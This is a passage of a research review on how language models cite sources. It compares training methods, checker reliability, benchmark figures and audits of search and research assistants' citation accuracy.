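Chuang and colleagues started with LongCite-8B, a model that other researchers had trained to cite individual sentences. For each statement, they generated ten sets of citations and kept the one with the highest reward, without changing the statement. They then used about 2,000 documents with questions for preference training, treating the selected citations as the better answer and the original ones as the worse.

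| Method | Citation F1, five datasets | Citation F1, government report summaries | Tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 | 84.5 | 83.5 |
| Best of ten | 77.5 | 89.3 | 93.4 |
| Preference training | 77.9 | 89.1 | 105.7 |
| Preference training, then best of ten | 79.1 | 89.2 | 94.7 |

Preference training barely changed answer quality, which went from 69.6 to 69.8, but it risked teaching the model to cite more text instead of better text. To counter this, the researchers added random nearby sentences to the worse answer's citations when they were shorter than the better answer's. Citation F1 on one dataset rose from 64.1 before training to 71.5 with this step, but fell to 60.5 without it.

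SelfCite avoids training and grading with the same support checker because its reward comes from the model's own probabilities and its scores come from GPT-4o. But GPT-4o judged only whether the cited text supported the statements. The results therefore show that a reward for reliance leads to citations that better support the statements, but not how often the trained model relied on the text it cited.

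Deletion may also be a weak test of whether a model answered from the passages or from memory. When Abbas and colleagues tried it on six models, deleting one passage at a time scored 0.541 to 0.667, where 0.5 is guessing. Comparing the probability of the disputed date with and without the passages did better, averaging 0.79, but was still too inaccurate for flagging individual claims. These methods measure what the model could have written without the source, but a model that already knew the date may still have taken it from the passage.

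### Selecting evidence before writing

Another response to post-rationalization is to choose the evidence first. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, divide the work into three steps. The model selects short pieces of the source, groups them into a plan with one group for each sentence, and then writes the sentences in order. When it writes sentence $s_{i+1}$, its evidence is the next group, $C_{i+1}$:

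$$P(s_{i+1} \mid s_1, \dots, s_i, C_{i+1})$$

That group becomes the sentence's citation. Slobodkin and colleagues also made a version that plans and writes in a single pass, and compared it with prompting the same model, Gemini, to cite whole documents as it wrote. Human annotators judged both.

| Task | Method | Fully supported sentences | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of several documents | Cite whole documents | 89.3% | 47 seconds |
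| Summaries of several documents | Select evidence first | 79.9% | 22 seconds |
| Long answers to questions | Cite whole documents | 87.6% | 59 seconds |
| Long answers to questions | Select evidence first | 94.4% | 35 seconds |

For summaries, the cited text averaged 75 tokens per sentence, compared with 844 for whole documents. Of the 109 sentences that annotators judged unsupported, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same or a neighbouring sentence of the source.

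Slobodkin and colleagues found that the model mostly took these extra details from the surrounding text, which it could do because it still receives the documents with the selected pieces marked. ReClaim prevents this by hiding the rest of the source from the model that writes the sentence, but in both systems that model can still draw on memory. Memory may also affect the selection, since a model that already associates the bridge with 3 March may select passage A because the passage agrees with that date. Selecting evidence first ensures that it is available when the model writes the sentence, but doesn't ensure that it influences what the model writes.

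### Is attention an explanation?

PINOCCHIO's matching checks assume that attention shows which text the model is drawing on. Researchers were already disputing that assumption in 2019.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different attention should lead to a different prediction. They tested mainly LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads words in sequence, on tasks such as classifying film reviews. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings, attention in the film review task scored about 0.37 against a gradient-based measure and 0.30 against the effect of deleting each word.

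They also searched for different attention weights that left the prediction unchanged. In one negative review, the original weights emphasized "waste", while the new ones emphasized "was". The model's output was 0.01, or strongly negative, in both cases. A reader shown the original weights would probably believe that "waste" decided the prediction, but the new weights point to "was" instead. Changing the attention did change the prediction in some cases, such as records of patients with diabetes.

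Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each text, independently of the part of the network that calculates them, so no trained model had produced the alternative weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete models to make the same predictions with different attention. They succeeded, although the differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. They then gave the attention weights to a simpler model that reads each word without its context. On the diabetes records, this model had an F1 of 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with the alternative ones and 0.404 with equal weights. The original weights therefore contained useful information about which words mattered.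 On the anaemia records, another of the four datasets, the alternative weights worked just as well.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter defend attention as a plausible explanation, but concede that alternative attention weights should worry anyone who treats attention as the only faithful explanation of a prediction. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that a prediction may have several valid explanations. They did not test models that generate text.

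The ContextCite experiments are closer to PINOCCHIO's task because they included news summaries. There too, how well average attention worked depended on the model. With Llama-3-8B, it identified influential sentences nearly as well as ContextCite did, but with Phi-3-mini it did so poorly. King and colleagues did not test whether the passages PINOCCHIO uses had influenced BART.

This uncertainty doesn't affect the engineer's record. If PINOCCHIO accepts "closed" because the most attended passage contains it, that is the real reason the program accepted the word. But an investigator can't conclude that the same passage led BART to propose it.

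### Trust without checking

A citation helps readers catch errors only if they look at the source, but it can raise their trust even if they don't. In the experiment in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants asked a website their own questions and received answers with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant, and others came at random from earlier questions. Participants reported more trust in answers with citations, even when the citations were random.

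Participants who checked the citations reported less trust. They may have lost trust because of what they found, or checked because they already had doubts. The researchers had predicted the second, reasoning that people monitor what they don't trust. If they are right, the readers who most need to check are the least likely to, because a citation has already reassured them.

Slobodkin and colleagues' short citations cut annotators' checking time by 40% to 50%. But the researchers paid them to check every sentence, so this result doesn't show that ordinary readers would check more often.

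## How accurate each approach is, and which figures can be compared

The headline figures for these systems run from about 42% to 84%, but they can't be used to rank the systems because they measure different things. Some give the share of summaries that are supported, while others give the share of citations that are correct or that match the source a person chose. One is an average that includes format and coverage as well as accuracy. Several also leave out difficult cases.

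| System | Task | Figure | What it measures | Judge | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PINOCCHIO | News summaries | 42.2% | Summaries that the article fully supports | Human annotators | Articles for which it wrote nothing |
| GopherCite | Google search questions | 80.0% | Answers that are plausible and supported by their quotation | Human raters | Questions removed by a filter |
| LongT5 with copied questions | Summaries that answer a query | 58.3% | Cited sentences that their citations fully support | Human raters | Sentences without citations |
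| SIDE | Sources for Wikipedia claims | 48.3% | Claims for which it ranked the editor's source first | Match with the editor | Sources missing from its web snapshot |
| AttriCite | Sources for passages in papers | 59.8% | Passages for which it chose the author's citation | Match with the author | Sources that a simple search ranked below 20th |
| CaLF | Answers to questions | 72.3 | Citation F1 | Support checker | Nothing |
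| RSAT | Questions about tables | 0.826 | Probability that the cited cells support a step | The checker used in its training | Nothing |
| sui-1 | Summaries of long documents | 84.2% | Average of five yes-or-no questions, none about citations | Unnamed language model | Nothing |
| Cite-While-You-Generate | Clinical summaries | 76.3 | Citation F1 against reference citations | GPT model that chose the references | Cases with images |

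The same text can get very different scores under different measures. The bridge summary has a citation recall of 75% and a precision of 80%. It fails PINOCCHIO's measure because the sentence about 1931 keeps it from being fully supported. The tests for SIDE and AttriCite couldn't score it, since no editor or author chose sources for it.

The gap between the percentage of sentences that are supported and the percentage of whole texts that are fully supported grows with length. If each sentence independently has a 90% chance of being supported, a ten-sentence summary has only a 35% chance of being fully supported (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Later papers sometimes confuse the two measures. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues (2025) found 50% to 90% of *responses* from seven models not fully supported by their sources. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery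 (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, give the same range for *statements*. The first version is more plausible because it comes with a separate figure for statements, about 30% unsupported for GPT-4o with web search.

Abstention also changes the figures. PINOCCHIO's 42.2%, for example, falls to 31.6% if the count includes every summary requested.

Schreieder and colleagues found 300 measures in the 134 papers they reviewed, but only two evaluation frameworks that more than one paper used. They recommend comparing a system's citations with the correct evidence if people have marked it, and otherwise testing whether the sources support the text. In both cases, they also recommend measuring whether the text is correct.

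### Comparisons on the same data

ALCE, one of the two reused frameworks, is the closest thing to a common test for trained citation. Three of the papers discussed earlier tested ChatGPT on it and got citation F1 scores of 71.2 to 73.0 on ASQA and 48.2 to 50.5 on ELI5. A two-point gap between papers may therefore reflect only a difference in setup.

Four trained systems scored higher than that: FRONT, LongT5 with generated questions, the model that Huang and colleagues trained with separate rewards, and A3. Their scores range from 73.6 to 85.7 on ASQA and from 56.9 to 64.5 on ELI5. Training can make a small model cite better than a prompted ChatGPT, at least as measured by ALCE's checker. But on ELI5, each of the four covered less of the expected content than the prompted ChatGPT or GPT-4 in its own paper.

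Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing while writing with adding citations afterwards. For each approach, they tested prompting alone, a fine-tuned model, a system with retrieval, and a more complex system with several steps. All but one of the methods used Llama-3.1-8B. They also adapted four datasets to suit both approaches. For example, they wrote uncited answers to ALCE's questions for the second approach to annotate.

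These are the main results they highlight. Correctness here is an F1 score against the dataset's own citations.

| Dataset | Correctness, citing while writing | Correctness, citing afterwards | Coverage, citing while writing | Coverage, citing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (questions) | 21% | 42% | 37% | 75% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 12% | 12% | 65% | 78% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 27% | 26% | 97% | 99% |
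| FEVER (fact checking) | 94% | 75% | 27% | 74% |

Citing after writing had higher coverage than citing while writing on all four datasets. Each approach had higher correctness on one dataset, and they were about equal on the other two. Using retrieval made a larger difference than when the citations were added. On FEVER, it raised the correctness of citing while writing from 27% with prompting alone to 77%.

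The coverage figures are hard to interpret. Saxena and colleagues define coverage as the share of the dataset's citations that appear in the response, which is nearly the same as their definition of recall. But if the 27% coverage on FEVER were recall, correctness could not exceed 43%, even with perfect precision, and they report correctness of 94%. Coverage probably measures how much of the expected content the response includes, as it does in the CaLF paper that they cite for the term.

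Two library experts also judged 100 outputs for each method and dataset. When citations were added afterwards, they found every claim supported in 78% of outputs, and citations that were invented or came from outside the dataset's sources in 37%. When citations were written along the way, the figures were 69% and 41%. Citing afterwards did better on both measures, and Saxena and colleagues recommend it for high-stakes work. They recommend citing while writing only for strict checks of individual claims.

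The study doesn't settle whether training helps. Its two fine-tuned models, LongCite-8B and CiteBART, differ in more than timing. CiteBART uses the older BART model and was trained to recommend citations for academic papers. Saxena and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning adds small improvements and can't replace retrieval. But they tested fine-tuning and retrieval as separate categories, so the results don't show how much training would add to a system that already retrieves good passages.

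Saxena and colleagues also report that adding citations after writing took a moderate amount of time, while the elaborate form of citing while writing was much slower. *C²-Cite* (2026) makes nearly the opposite point, that a model trained to cite needs only one pass, while tracing sources afterwards from a model's internal signals adds a second stage. Both can be right, because the slow system that Saxena and colleagues tested prompts the model to reason in steps and then adds a step to make sure that evidence is present. A model trained to write citation marks doesn't need these steps.

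Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy compared four methods on the same six small models and the same 500 questions about tables. Besides RSAT and fine-tuning alone, they tried prompting, and a two-pass method in which an untrained model answered first and then listed the supporting cells. The averages over the six models are as follows:

| Method | Readable output | Support score | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
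| Prompting | 37.8% | 0.033 | 0.153 |
| Citing afterwards | 11.9% | 0.012 | 0.053 |
| Fine-tuning alone | 98.8% | 0.224 | 0.497 |
| RSAT | 99.3% | 0.826 | 0.585 |

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy's results don't establish their conclusion that a model must cite as it reasons and can't add citations later. The two-pass method failed mainly because the program couldn't read its output. If unreadable outputs scored zero, the readable ones averaged about 0.10 for support, slightly above the 0.09 for prompting. The comparison also mixes timing with training, since only the models that cited during their reasoning were trained. Training a model for the second pass, or using a program to match each step to cells, would be a fairer test.

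The experiment shows that training small models to cite can take little computing time. Training and testing all six models took 18.4 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor, or between two and six hours per model. Reinforcement learning took 874 minutes of that, and supervised fine-tuning took 68. The total doesn't include generating the training examples, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote.

None of these studies compares a PINOCCHIO-style check with a model trained to cite, and the test of attention on clinical summaries didn't include a trained model. PINOCCHIO produces no citations, so a comparison would have to measure whether the source supports the claims. Researchers could give the same articles to three versions of one summarizer (unchanged, with the checks, and trained to cite), then have people judge the results, counting each missing summary. The closest existing evidence comes from separate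 experiments, in which PINOCCHIO's checks raised the share of fully supported summaries, while adding citations to LongT5's training barely changed how well the passages supported its text. Those experiments used different summarizers, sources and judges, so they don't show that the checks would work better than training.

### How reliable the checkers and judges are

Most of the scores above depend on a support checker or a language model acting as a judge. In *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2026) measured how often such models agree with people about small pieces of a claim. They broke generated texts into question-answer pairs that each state one relation. One summary mentioned "a man who died of measles", but according to the article, the cause was still unknown. The article supports the pair "Who died? A man" but not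 "How did someone die? From measles".

Three people labelled each of 3,098 pairs, taken from XSUM summaries, biographies written by language models, and answers from search engines such as Bing Chat and Perplexity. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was between 0.67 and 0.78. Agreement was 0.35 when earlier annotators marked individual words in the same XSUM summaries.

The table gives each model's accuracy averaged over supported and unsupported pairs, as in the FactCC tests, so guessing scores 50%.

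| Model | XSUM summaries | Biographies | Search answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUE, the checker used by ALCE | 61.4% | 72.5% | 68.5% |
| TrueTeacher | 68.9% | 71.7% | 57.8% |
| MiniCheck | 70.4% | 78.0% | 76.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, prompted | 70.0% | 78.0% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 75.7% | 82.4% | 79.2% |

ALCE's checker did worst on the summaries, even though it has 11 billion parameters and MiniCheck has 770 million. The tests differ, so these results can't be compared directly with the much higher 85.1% accuracy that Gao, Yen and colleagues found for the same checker on recall judgements. Their test measured ordinary accuracy on whole sentences, which can be high if most sentences are supported and the checker usually labels sentences as supported.

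Some of the errors come from where the cutoff between yes and no is set. Cattan and colleagues also measured how well the models ranked supported pairs above unsupported ones, regardless of the cutoff. On search answers, TrueTeacher scored 80.5 by this measure, slightly ahead of TRUE at 79.1, although TrueTeacher's yes-or-no verdicts were much worse. A developer with some labelled examples could choose a better cutoff, but the standard citation measures use a fixed one.

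The unusual question format doesn't seem to explain the errors. When the researchers turned the pairs into ordinary statements, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell by 3.3 to 6.3 points.

A checker's errors can also make good and bad systems look more alike. Suppose that it judges 76% of supported sentences and 76% of unsupported sentences correctly, roughly GPT-4o's overall accuracy on the XSUM summaries. If the source supports a share *s* of a system's sentences, the checker will accept

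$$0.76s + 0.24(1 - s) = 0.24 + 0.52s$$

A system with 90% support would score 70.8%, and one with 70% support would score 60.4%, so a real gap of 20 points would look like about ten. The checker would still rank the two systems correctly if it made the same errors on both. But checkers accept copied text more readily, which favours systems that copy more.

Human labels contain errors too. Earlier annotators had marked ten of the 74 XSUM summaries as fully supported, but the new annotators found unsupported pairs in them. Cattan and colleagues reviewed these ten and found that seven contained errors, two were open to interpretation, and one had been mislabeled by the new annotators. One of the seven said that the United States had suspended talks meant "to broker" a ceasefire, but the article said the talks were meant to sustain one.

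Newer judges can do better on some tasks. Xu and colleagues had Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning check claims against web pages, using five labels from clear support to no mention. Two people reviewed 100 of its verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. However, they saw the same references Grok had matched to each claim, so they may not have noticed evidence it had missed elsewhere. "Clear" verdicts also made up 85% of all its verdicts but only 20% of the sample.

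In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 mini the harder task of deciding whether a sentence in a research report was invented, relied on uncited material, lacked a citation, had too few citations, needed no citation or was correct. The model chose the same label as people for 76% of 50 sentences. The difference between 98% and 76% may come from the tasks as much as from the models, so a judge that is reliable on one task may not be reliable on another.

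### Search and research assistants in use

Google's AI Overviews are machine-written answers at the top of its search results, each with links to sources. Xu and colleagues collected 7,583 of them between 13 March and 21 April 2026 by entering trending searches from a computer in the United States. They split the text into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not properly support 11.0% of them. The pages did not mention 7.0% of all the claims, contradicted 2.7% and gave conflicting information about 1.4%. According to one overview, for example, the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but the cited pages described a single loop around it.

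Some of the 7.0% may have had support on cited pages that the researchers did not read, such as those on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. Those three sites alone accounted for about 13% of citations. But Grok compared each claim with all of the overview's sources together, so a claim could pass even if the link next to it led to the wrong page. Just over half of the searches were about sports, so the rate may not apply to medical or legal questions.

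Onweller, Lumer and colleagues found much lower support when models wrote research reports (*Cited but Not Verified*, May 2026). They ran 14 models in their own research agent and had a language model compare the cited text with each source. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Runs with valid citations | Working links | Pages on the right topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
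| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Nearly all of the leading models' links worked, and most led to relevant pages, but the pages often did not support the stated facts. A reader who only glances at a source could easily miss this. Newer models weren't always better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2.

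The scoring was strict, however. A citation at the end of a passage counted for every uncited sentence before it, and the judge compared the text with each source separately. The bridge sentence that needs passages A and C would therefore fail twice. Onweller and colleagues adjusted their judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions, but don't report how often it agreed with people. They also report using 130 questions, but the success rates for all 14 models fit a sample of 30.

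The share of supported facts fell as the agent did more research. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from two to 150, it dropped from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute the drop to information overload. Longer reports might also have more sentences sharing one citation, which the study's scoring rule penalizes.

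Citation accuracy was higher in an earlier test. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites results from a 2025 benchmark in which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from what appears to be the same benchmark, but none of the 14 models in their main comparison reached 78%. The systems and the scoring both differed, so this doesn't show that citation accuracy has declined.

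Averages can also hide where the bad citations are. *Retrieved but Not Read* (October 2026) describes a test in which models with web search checked fact sheets that contained an outdated line. About 10% of all citations were unfaithful by the paper's definition, but the rate was 1.4% (7 of 485) when the model's verdict was right and 58% (53 of 91) when it missed the outdated line or passed the sheet as accurate.

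Models also leave out sources they may have used. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 171,264 conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They report that search results supported most of the content, but that some claims matched results the assistant had found and not cited. A measure of whether existing citations are accurate would miss these uncited sources.

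These measurements can't show which training method works best, because an assistant's citations also depend on its search engine and instructions, and the studies don't vary the training while holding everything else constant. Instructions alone can change behaviour considerably. When Amani and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3, it searched the web for 478 of 1,000 prompts, down from 634.

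Hirsch and colleagues traced errors to particular stages of three open-source research systems, each of which divides the work among several agents. The agents that condensed one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the sentences or extracts tested. In one of the systems, Nvidia's AI-Q, the rate was 62.0% for summaries that combined all the documents from a search. AI-Q's main agent introduced about 85% of the errors in the final reports when it assembled the text. Roughly 31% of that agent's errors were invented content, and the rest were citation mistakes.

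The researchers then told the main agent not to use uncited material and gave it extracts from the sources instead of another agent's notes. Citation recall rose by 5% and precision by three to seven percentage points, without additional training or loss of quality.
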